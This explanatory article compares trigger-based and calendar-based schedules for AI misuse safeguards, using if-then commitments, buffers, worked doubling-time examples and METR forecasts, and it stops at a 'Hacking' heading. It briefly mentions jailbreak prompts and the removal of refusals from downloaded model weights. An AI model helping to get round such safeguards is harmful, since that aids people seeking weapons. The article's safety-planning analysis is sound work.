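# Trigger-based and calendar-based schedules for AI misuse safeguards

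## What are trigger-based and calendar-based safeguard schedules?

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder for people to do serious harm with AI. AI developers build some, such as filters that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons. Governments and the wider society provide others, such as controls on who can order synthetic DNA. Safeguards cost money, take time to build and often get in the way of legitimate users, so someone has to decide when each one starts. On a trigger-based schedule, people start building or using a safeguard when a measured capability reaches a set level. On a calendar-based schedule, a safeguard starts or falls due on dates planners fix in advance, usually from a forecast.

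Filters against biological weapons can follow either a trigger-based or a calendar-based schedule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses additional AI systems to scan prompts and answers for dangerous material, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A developer could promise to run such filters on any model that passes a specified test, such as coaching amateurs through a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making a weapon. Or it could promise to run them on all its models from 1 January 2028, because it expects dangerous models at about that time. If capability grows exactly as forecast, the two promises have the same effect. If it grows faster, dangerous models arrive before the date, but the trigger still brings in the filters, provided that the test works and someone acts on the result. If it grows slower, the date imposes filters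 on users before they are needed.

### If-then commitments

A trigger-based schedule usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, using chemical and biological weapons as the worked example.

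The commitment starts from what Karnofsky calls a tripwire capability. In the example, a model crosses the tripwire when its advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Such a tripwire marks the danger level, the capability at which the safeguard has to be working.

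Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because that would require amateurs to make and release weapons. Developers instead rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous domain. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes several, from the most informative to the most practical. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a pathogen that does not spread between people. A human expert could stand in for a future AI over chat, to show where advice helps most. The most practical option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, as most evaluations did in 2024. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well doesn't show that a model is near it.

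In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals" for models that already pass the easy tests. These are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so. If a model passes them too, developers have no practical way to show that it lacks the tripwire capability, and Karnofsky argues that they should then act as though it may well have it.

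Under the "then" half of the example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Until the developer can meet both requirements, it neither deploys nor stores such a model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Anthropic has since made its promise to pause conditional on what its competitors do.

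### Buffers and lags

If a test signals danger only when a model reaches the danger level, developers have no time to respond. They therefore set an alert level at a lower level of capability and start responding when a model reaches it. The gap between the two levels is the buffer, which can usefully be measured in doublings of capability. The doubling time is how long a capability measure takes to double.

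Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, had a buffer of this kind. The company aimed for a sixfold gap in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and planned to test after every fourfold increase. The buffer was therefore about 2.6 doublings, and tests were 2 doublings apart. If a model fell just short of the alert level at one test, only about 0.6 of a doubling might remain in the buffer by the next. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

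Growth takes a certain time to cross the buffer. This is the warning time, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. Two delays use it up:

- The detection lag runs from the moment a capability reaches the alert level to a decision to act on it. It includes the wait for the next test, the testing itself and any argument over what the results mean. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testers were likely to draw out less of what a model could do.
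- The build time runs from the decision to act until the safeguard works.

Safeguards that run on a developer's own servers are also affected by the diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its availability in models that anyone can download. People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals and run it without filters, so once the diffusion lag has passed, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the firms that sell DNA.

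### What a trigger should measure

A danger level defined by capability is a proxy for how much harm is likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which are capabilities at which a developer needs extra safety measures, from risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a system to do a given amount of economic damage.

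In principle, the risk threshold is the better trigger, because harm depends on how many malicious people can reach a model and how well society has prepared, as well as on what the model can do. But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably for AI, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use training compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous can change even if the model doesn't. For example, better screening of DNA orders would raise that level, so a trigger chosen before the screening existed would fire too early.

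The danger level is also not a sharp line in practice. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but no test could definitely show whether they had crossed it. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that imagining a single "risk line" had been a mistake.

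In the tripwire sketch, Karnofsky proposed six candidate capabilities: help for amateurs with basic chemical or biological weapons, help for state programmes with advanced ones, state-level hacking, much faster discovery of software vulnerabilities, much cheaper persuasion, and the automation of AI research. Each had to meet several criteria, including a plausible route to damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more and a need for safeguards that are hard to put in place. Karnofsky sees no need for an if-then commitment where quick, cheap measures would do, because developers can adopt them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. This is sensible, but it reserves triggers for slow and costly safeguards, which suffer most from a late start.

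### Agreement without a shared forecast

The main attraction of if-then commitments is political, because people who disagree about when models will become dangerous can accept the same promise. Someone who thinks the tripwire is a year away expects important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks models will never reach it expects to pay for little beyond testing. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called the approach "worldview-agnostic", since the restrictions never apply if the dangerous capabilities never appear.

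The agreement specifies what must be true at the tripwire, but not how much to spend beforehand. A company that will need filters that resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions) has to decide how many engineers to put on them this year, and the right number depends on when it will need the filters. The two people who signed the same promise are therefore likely to disagree again over the budget. Karnofsky expected companies to forecast when they would need their safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a developer that predicts tripwire capabilities "in N years" and staffs its teams to have the restrictions and the security ready by then. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, made the forecast part of the trigger, so the company would harden its security if it reached "high" risk or forecast that it would.

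Legislation has the same problem on a longer timescale. Transformer warned that if lawmakers start only when a model crosses a tripwire and then need another 24 months, the law may arrive too late.

### Calendar-based schedules

A calendar-based schedule starts with a forecast. Suppose planners expect models to reach the danger level in January 2029. They subtract a margin for error, say six months, which gives a due date of July 2028. If the safeguard takes 18 months to build, work must start in January 2027. The margin serves the same purpose as the buffer in a trigger-based schedule, but planners measure it in months, so the number of doublings it covers depends on how fast capability actually grows. Finally, planners set a rule for who may change the dates, on what evidence, and whether a delay requires a public explanation. Without such a rule, planners either ignore new evidence or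 postpone the dates whenever they become inconvenient.

Anthropic has run a schedule of roughly this form since February 2026. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) judges it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. A system that investigates attempted cyber attacks with little or no human help is due on 1 January 2027, and a broad upgrade of the company's security is due on 1 July 2027. If AI systems reach that capability in early 2027, the first goal will have been due only weeks earlier, and the second will not be due until months afterward.

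Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its goals as targets for public grading and "not hard commitments". Anthropic can revise them, but it publicly logs each change with its reasons and says it will strive not to weaken goals simply because it cannot carry them out. In May 2026, for example, it postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader security upgrade.

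Dates suit organisations because budgets, hiring and law all work to them. A manager can recruit for a system due in January much more easily than for one due when a test result changes. Anthropic gives coordination as a reason for publishing its goals, since many of them need work from departments that do not report to one another. But it credits its older if-then policy with a similar effect, so triggers can create urgency too. Urgency seems to depend on whether the goal is near and concrete. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalled that the company worked urgently on its first set of stricter safeguards but without that urgency on the next set, whose aims were "daunting and abstract".

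European Union lawmakers recently chose fixed dates over a trigger. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as employment and education. For one large group of systems, the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate compliance aids were available, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. The proposal also had backstop dates, when a safeguard starts even if no trigger has fired. Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and kept the dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, hoping for more clarity and predictability, as a parliamentary spokesperson told Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial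 Intelligence* (2026) announced the final adoption in June 2026. Although the rejected trigger depended on paperwork rather than a measured capability, and the rules reach well beyond deliberate misuse, the episode is still decent evidence that legislators are more comfortable with fixed dates than with triggers.

### Starting to build and switching on

The rule "If a model passes this test, filters must be in place" can describe two different plans. The developer might start building the filters only after the model passes, or build them beforehand and switch them on once it passes.

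Anthropic's filters followed the second plan. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it was already building them as part of a stricter package of protections called ASL-3. Its next major model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the package, but the company went ahead with it "in anticipation of near future model releases", according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It switched the protections on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether that model required them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that doing so early let the company develop, test and refine the safeguards before it needed them. By then Anthropic had been building the filters for at least seven months. If it had started only when it could no longer rule out the danger, it would have had to hold Opus 4 back or release it without them.

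A trigger that starts work on a safeguard needs a warning time longer than the detection lag and the build time combined. A trigger that only switches on a safeguard that is already built needs to cover the detection lag and perhaps a few more days, so it can be set much closer to the danger level and will raise fewer false alarms. However, somebody must then use a forecast, rather than a trigger, to decide when to start building. A switch-on trigger therefore usually depends on a calendar-based build schedule, even if that schedule is unwritten.

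If the capability arrives late, building a safeguard early wastes engineers' time, but using it early can also block a biologist's legitimate question. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters may occasionally stop harmless queries and that they add moderate computing costs. These drawbacks are a fair reason to build safeguards early and switch them on later. That approach works less well for security, because a company cannot protect weights that a thief has already copied, and it works badly where nobody knows what to build. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, for the safeguards after ASL-3, Anthropic seemed to face a choice between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that might not be enough.

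A single commitment can contain both kinds of trigger. The Anthropic roadmap has one that applies "if and when" the company determines that its models could help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic will then extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, which largely means switching on and widening what it already runs. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and draw up recommendations for early detection and response. As the roadmap is worded, this second piece of work comes after the determination, and governments would then have to build whatever Anthropic recommends.

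## How do errors about growth rates affect each schedule?

Whether a developer can finish a safeguard after its trigger fires depends largely on how fast capability is growing. So does whether a date that planners chose years ago turns out to be early enough. Suppose that one number, C, measures a dangerous capability, and that it doubles at a steady pace:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here C₀ is the capability of today's best models, t is the number of months from now and D is the doubling time. If D is 8 months, capability reaches twice today's level in month 8 and four times in month 16. A danger level four doublings above today's models is then 32 months away.

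The same D gives the warning time:

warning time = D × log₂(danger level / alert level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings in the buffer. If the danger level is eight times the alert level, the buffer is three doublings, which take 24 months when D is 8 months and 12 months when D is 4 months.

A trigger-based schedule has safeguards ready in time only if the warning time is at least as long as the detection lag plus the build time. A calendar-based schedule does so only if work starts early enough to finish by the time models reach the danger level.

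A wrong estimate of D affects a calendar-based schedule over the whole distance from today's models to the danger level. It affects a trigger-based schedule only over the buffer between the trigger and the danger level, because by the time the trigger is reached, testing has shown that models have covered the rest.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The danger level is four doublings above today's best models and the alert level is one doubling above, so the buffer is three doublings. The safeguard takes 12 months to build. The detection lag is at most 4 months, and the calculation assumes the full 4. The 12-month build time is a guess, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that severe risks may well need "significant resources and lead-time".

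Nobody knows whether D is 4, 8 or 16 months. One group of calendar planners assumes 8, so it starts in month 20 and finishes in month 32. A more cautious group assumes 4, so it starts in month 4 and finishes in month 16. Neither group adds a further margin for error.

| Actual doubling time | Models reach the danger level | Trigger | Calendar assuming D = 8 | Calendar assuming D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
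| 4 months | Month 16 | Ready in month 20: 4 months late | Ready in month 32: 16 months late | Ready in month 16: on time |
| 8 months | Month 32 | Ready in month 24: 8 months early | Ready in month 32: on time | Ready in month 16: 16 months early |
| 16 months | Month 64 | Ready in month 32: 32 months early | Ready in month 32: 32 months early | Ready in month 16: 48 months early |

When growth is fast and D = 8, the trigger-based schedule does much better than the calendar-based one, because models reach the alert level in month 4 and work starts by month 8 instead of month 20. The trigger-based schedule is still late, because three doublings at 4 months each give 12 months of warning and the response takes 16 months.

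When growth is slow, the same three doublings give 48 months of warning. The developer needs only 16, so the safeguard sits idle for 32 months. A fixed buffer is therefore too short when growth is fast and wasteful when it is slow. Under the cautious calendar, the safeguard is never late in this example, but it is ready four years early when growth is slow.

The table somewhat understates how well calendars perform, because sensible planners revise their dates. With a doubling time of 4 months, planners who expected one doubling by month 8 would see two. If they started building at once, they would finish the safeguard in month 20, the same month as under the trigger. But planners who move their dates whenever measured capability differs from what they expected are in effect using a trigger, without having agreed beforehand what sets it off.

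### Which errors a trigger corrects

A trigger's main advantage is that it adjusts to when growth starts. Suppose D is 8 months, but today's models are already one doubling better than the planners believed. Danger then arrives in month 24, and the calendar for D = 8 delivers the safeguard 8 months late. Because models have already reached the alert level, the trigger delivers it in month 16, 8 months early. If growth instead stalls for a year before models reach the alert level, the trigger fires a year later and the safeguard is still ready 8 months early.

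A trigger gives no such protection if people are wrong about where the danger lies. If amateurs can do serious harm with a model one doubling weaker than anyone thought, the buffer is really two doublings. The safeguard is then ready just in time at D = 8 and 8 months late at D = 4. Maintenance engineers face this problem when they choose between servicing a machine on fixed dates and servicing it when sensors detect wear. *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance* (de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga, 2017) explains that the benefit of the sensors depends on, among other things, how accurate they are, how long a repair takes to set up and how much machines vary in the level of wear at which they fail.

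Tests can give the wrong level of capability even when they measure its growth rate well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

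If tests in the worked example read too low by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, 1.8 doublings of the buffer would be left when the trigger fired. At D = 8, that gives 14.4 months of warning, but the response takes 16 months. The error cancels out if developers set the danger level on the same faulty scale, but they usually base it on what a malicious person could do in the real world.

Weak tests shrink the buffer in a similar way. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a formal model of dangerous-capability testing that measures the lag by how far AI advances between crossing a threshold and a test detecting it. In one illustration, danger rises by one unit per time step, and a fourfold cut in the tests' sensitivity lengthens the expected lag from 0.5 to 1.5 steps. If evaluators also have few tests for dangers just above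 the threshold, the less sensitive set has a 40% chance of missing the crossing. These numbers are simulated, but they suggest that part of the detection lag should be measured in doublings. Planners should subtract that part from the buffer before converting the remainder into months.

### How long the buffer has to be

Turning the condition for a trigger around gives a rule for the buffer:

buffer in doublings ≥ (detection lag + build time) / fastest plausible doubling time

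In the worked example, the response takes 16 months and the fastest plausible doubling time is 4 months, so the buffer has to be four doublings. The danger level is only four doublings away, so the alert level would have to be today's capability, and the trigger should fire today. If detection takes up to 4 of the 16 months, work starts by month 4 and ends by month 16, exactly as in the cautious calendar. The robust trigger and the cautious calendar are then the same plan, and arguing over which to adopt only delays the work. Starting work immediately would be slightly better than either, because capability is already known to have reached the alert level and there is no need to wait for detection.

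The two plans differ when the danger is further off. Suppose it is eight doublings away and each doubling takes 4, 8 or 16 months. A trigger with a four-doubling buffer fires halfway, in month 16, 32 or 64, and the safeguard is ready on time, 16 months early or 48 months early. A calendar that assumes four-month doublings has the safeguard ready in month 32 at any growth rate, which is on time, 32 months early or 96 months early. The trigger halves the wasted time because only half of the distance lies inside the buffer. Triggers are therefore more valuable the further away the danger is compared with the time it takes to respond.

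If-then commitments only "partially escape" the reliance on prediction, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Whoever sets the alert level must still forecast the fastest rate at which models could improve, even though they don't need to know when models will become dangerous. People who disagree about timelines are likely to disagree about this rate too. Even for software tasks, where the data are unusually good, METR (2026) obtained doubling times from 89 to 196 days depending on the starting year.

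A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. It estimates that a doubling time of about 3.5 months leaves roughly two years to prepare, or about seven doublings. If the doubling time were half as long, those seven doublings would take one year.

A trigger that only has to switch on a finished safeguard needs a buffer of about one doubling in this example, even at D = 4. Finishing only some stages of the build in advance also reduces the buffer needed, but by less.

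### When growth speeds up inside the buffer

The buffer rule uses the doubling time that will hold while models cross the buffer, which may be shorter than today's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The estimate also covers AI progress in general at one company, so it doesn't imply that any particular misuse capability is growing twice as fast.

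Still, planners should allow for growth to speed up. Suppose that D is 8 months when the trigger fires, and that the growth rate doubles after the first doubling inside the buffer. The warning time falls from 24 months to 16, which leaves no margin. If the growth rate triples instead, the warning time is about 13 months and the safeguard is nearly 3 months late. The calendar for D = 8 does worse, because its safeguard is ready in month 32, while danger arrives in month 24 if the growth rate doubles and month 21 if it triples.

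Since a speed-up is dangerous, the speed-up itself could be the trigger, and some developers take this approach for AI that improves AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares an Anthropic threshold, which it treats as a doubling of the rate of progress over a year, with an OpenAI threshold of a fivefold increase that lasts "several months". If "several" means three, both thresholds allow one extra year's worth of progress at the old rate. The LessWrong post reads "several" as six and criticizes OpenAI's threshold for letting roughly three years' worth of progress pass before the trigger fires.

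Even on the three-month reading, models make 15 months of ordinary progress during the wait to see whether the acceleration lasts. That is almost two doublings at an ordinary doubling time of 8 months. A trigger of this kind therefore needs a larger buffer than one based on a capability level.

### Choosing a date when the growth rate is uncertain

Planners who aim for the median date in their forecast will be late half the time. To keep the chance of being late to 10%, they have to finish by the 10th percentile, the date by which they think models have only a 10% chance of reaching the danger level.

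In the worked example, suppose they think D has a median of 8 months, with a 10% chance of being below 4 and a 10% chance of being above 16. If the forecast follows a lognormal distribution, a standard skewed shape, the median date for danger is month 32 and the 10th percentile is month 16. To keep the chance of being late to 5%, they would have to finish in month 13, which means starting within about a month. If they started today and finished in month 12, they would still have a 3% to 4% chance of being late.

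Under the same forecast, a trigger with a three-doubling buffer and a 16-month response is late whenever D is shorter than about 5.3 months, which has a probability of roughly 23%. That probability is much lower than for the median calendar but higher than for the cautious one. Lengthening the buffer to four doublings lowers it to 10%, but the trigger would then fire today.

The acceptable risk of finishing late depends on how much damage lateness does. Suppose each month late does nine times as much damage as each month early. Postponing the finish by a month is then worthwhile as long as the chance that danger has already arrived is below 10%. At 10%, the expected damage from postponing (0.1 × 9) equals the expected benefit (0.9 × 1), so the planners should aim for the 10th percentile of the danger's arrival date. If lateness were 99 times as bad, they should aim for the 1st percentile,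 which falls in month 9, but they cannot meet that date with a 12-month build.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to base security and safety policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines. They reason that a government loses far more by meeting a dangerous capability unprepared than by building the means to evaluate AI too soon. They also give reasons not to weight short timelines too heavily. Premature rules can favour large companies and hamper defensive uses of AI, and these losses are hard to see because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. They add that the argument for avoiding catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending.

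The advice to assume short timelines is strongest for cheap preparations such as testing capacity. It is weaker for a safeguard that blocks legitimate research every day it runs, because the harm from introducing it late is smaller relative to the harm from introducing it early. A safeguard that is ready 48 months early may also need rebuilding before anyone uses it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that it is difficult to anticipate which measures will suit capabilities far beyond the current frontier.

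### Jumps between releases

Capability has so far risen smoothly in the model, but companies release AI models one at a time, so what the public can use rises in steps. In the worst case, one model falls just short of the alert level and the next lands a full step above it. The buffer has to be long enough to absorb the step as well:

buffer in doublings ≥ largest plausible step + (detection lag + build time) / fastest plausible doubling time

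Suppose D is 8 months in the worked example, and a release in month 8 lifts models from just under the alert level to two doublings above it. Only one doubling of the buffer remains, so models reach the danger level in month 16. The trigger-based schedule has the safeguard ready in month 24, 8 months late. If the release had added more than three doublings, models would have crossed the alert and danger levels together, leaving no warning time. With the two-doubling jump, the cautious calendar still has the safeguard ready on time, in month 16, but the calendar for D = 8 is 16 months late.

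Steps as large as three doublings look rare on METR's measure. In METR's January 2026 estimates, OpenAI's time horizon rose from 121 minutes with o3 to 214 with GPT-5, or about 0.8 doublings. Anthropic's rose from 101 minutes with Claude Opus 4 to 320 with Opus 4.5, or about 1.7 doublings, though Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in between. But the confidence intervals are wide, at 58 to 170 minutes for Opus 4 and 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5, so the real step between them could have been very small or more than three doublings. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had not involved any very large jumps, despite much larger training runs.

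Particular skills can improve faster than this broad measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems where the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of its release. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions before its o3 model set the record.

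Some jumps also come from the way people measure. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass/fail result can flip from one model to the next even when the underlying score changes in arbitrarily small steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that abilities absent in one generation of models have appeared in the next, and that researchers still debate whether they really appear suddenly. The debate matters for where to set an alert level. A developer using a pass/fail test may see no progress until the model passes, whereas a score for partial success could give months of warning, unless the ability really does appear all at once.

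More frequent releases divide the same growth into smaller steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This did not match how people felt about the two steps, possibly because OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the data on early models are sparse.

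Developers can get a similar benefit by testing more often than they release. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes also applying the company's fourfold rule for tests to models partway through training. These tests can show that a model has reached the alert level before the finished version reaches the danger level.

Frequent releases don't shorten the time needed to respond, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. When the interval is shorter, the next change arrives before people have dealt with the last. They may still be protected if existing restrictions cover the new behaviour or the developer delays deployment. The size of each change and the existing safety margin also matter, so the rule includes both the step and the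 buffer.

### What the model leaves out

AI capability varies by domain. METR found exponential trends in several domains, but at very different levels, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. An alert level for software is therefore a poor guide to biology, and each domain needs its own estimates of D and of the distance to danger. Within a domain, the date an attack becomes possible depends on the slowest ability to develop if the attack requires several at once, and on the fastest route if any one of several would do. If there are three independent routes and planners accept a 10% chance of being late on each, the chance of being late on at least one is about 27%.

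A doubling may also represent a larger gain in capability at some points on a scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. Models could pass quickly through a buffer that covers a range where difficulty changes so little.

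Growth may not be exponential. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's later estimates show shorter doubling times for more recent periods, which are consistent with either a switch to faster exponential growth or a continuing acceleration. Continuing acceleration would be worse for planners. If the first doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, models in the worked example reach the danger level in month 23.6. The trigger-based schedule is then less than two weeks late, and the calendar-based schedule for D = 8 is more than 8 months late.

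Danger may also grow at a different pace from general ability. Bova and colleagues suggest the relationship could be S-shaped, with danger staying low for a long time as general ability improves and then climbing steeply. A trigger based on general benchmarks would give poor warning of that climb.

Finally, developers partly control growth and can pause, as Anthropic originally promised to do, but the model assumes that planners cannot control it. In the fast case of the worked example, a developer that held back its AI model for 4 months would close the gap that the trigger left. The pause would not close the gap for competitors' models, which would be twice as capable by the end of it, given a doubling time of 4 months.

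## How accurate have forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities been?

Most forecasters expected AI models to pass tests of dangerous skills later than they did, while several public warnings predicted visible damage from AI misuse too early. Sarma and colleagues find that too few of these forecasts have come due to judge how well calibrated forecasters are. Long-range forecasts are also unstable. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. But someone planning a safeguard mostly needs forecasts of particular skills over the next few years, which are easier to check.

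### Software

METR's time horizon has the longest record. To measure it, METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model six times on each, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

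In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and perhaps every 4 months in 2024. In January 2026 it repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run figure stayed the same, but the recent ones fell:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
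| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimated time horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper. For a danger level four doublings away, the revised doubling time since 2023 would have moved the expected date about four and a half months earlier, even though the models had not changed.

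These estimates cover models up to late 2025, and newer models are harder to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

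Forecasts of software skills have missed in both directions. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. The best model that month reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research, also predicted faster progress than occurred. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August. The best score was about 75%.

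The next forecasts underestimated the speed of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year, more than twice the January forecast's 80th percentile of 40 hours. The 12-hour figure is weak evidence by itself, because its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Better evidence is that, of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

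Cotra's guess also suggests that METR's own long-range extrapolation is too late. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) stood by a projection that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is less than one doubling from Cotra's 100 hours. If Cotra is right and growth continues at one doubling every 131 days, models will reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

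*AI 2027* at first seemed too fast but now seems slightly slow. After METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. The earlier judgment was based on a coding test and the later one on the speed of research. Still, planners who had dropped their early dates in August 2025 because of one disappointing model would have regretted it within about 15 months.

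### How much domains differ

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some guidance on when planners who have no trend for their own domain can reasonably use the one for software. It used existing scores from nine benchmarks and estimated how long tasks would take a person when nobody had timed them.

| Type of task | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
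| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Models were therefore about two years behind at operating computers, but were improving about as fast as they were at mathematics. The doubling time for one kind of desk work is a fair first guess for another, though the current level of ability is no guide. Even the doubling time doesn't carry over to self-driving. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slowing, but warned that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon.

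The comparison included no test of a misuse capability, so applying METR's doubling times to biological weapons is guesswork. METR listed two such tests as future experiments, one on exploiting software flaws and one on laboratory protocols.

### Hacking

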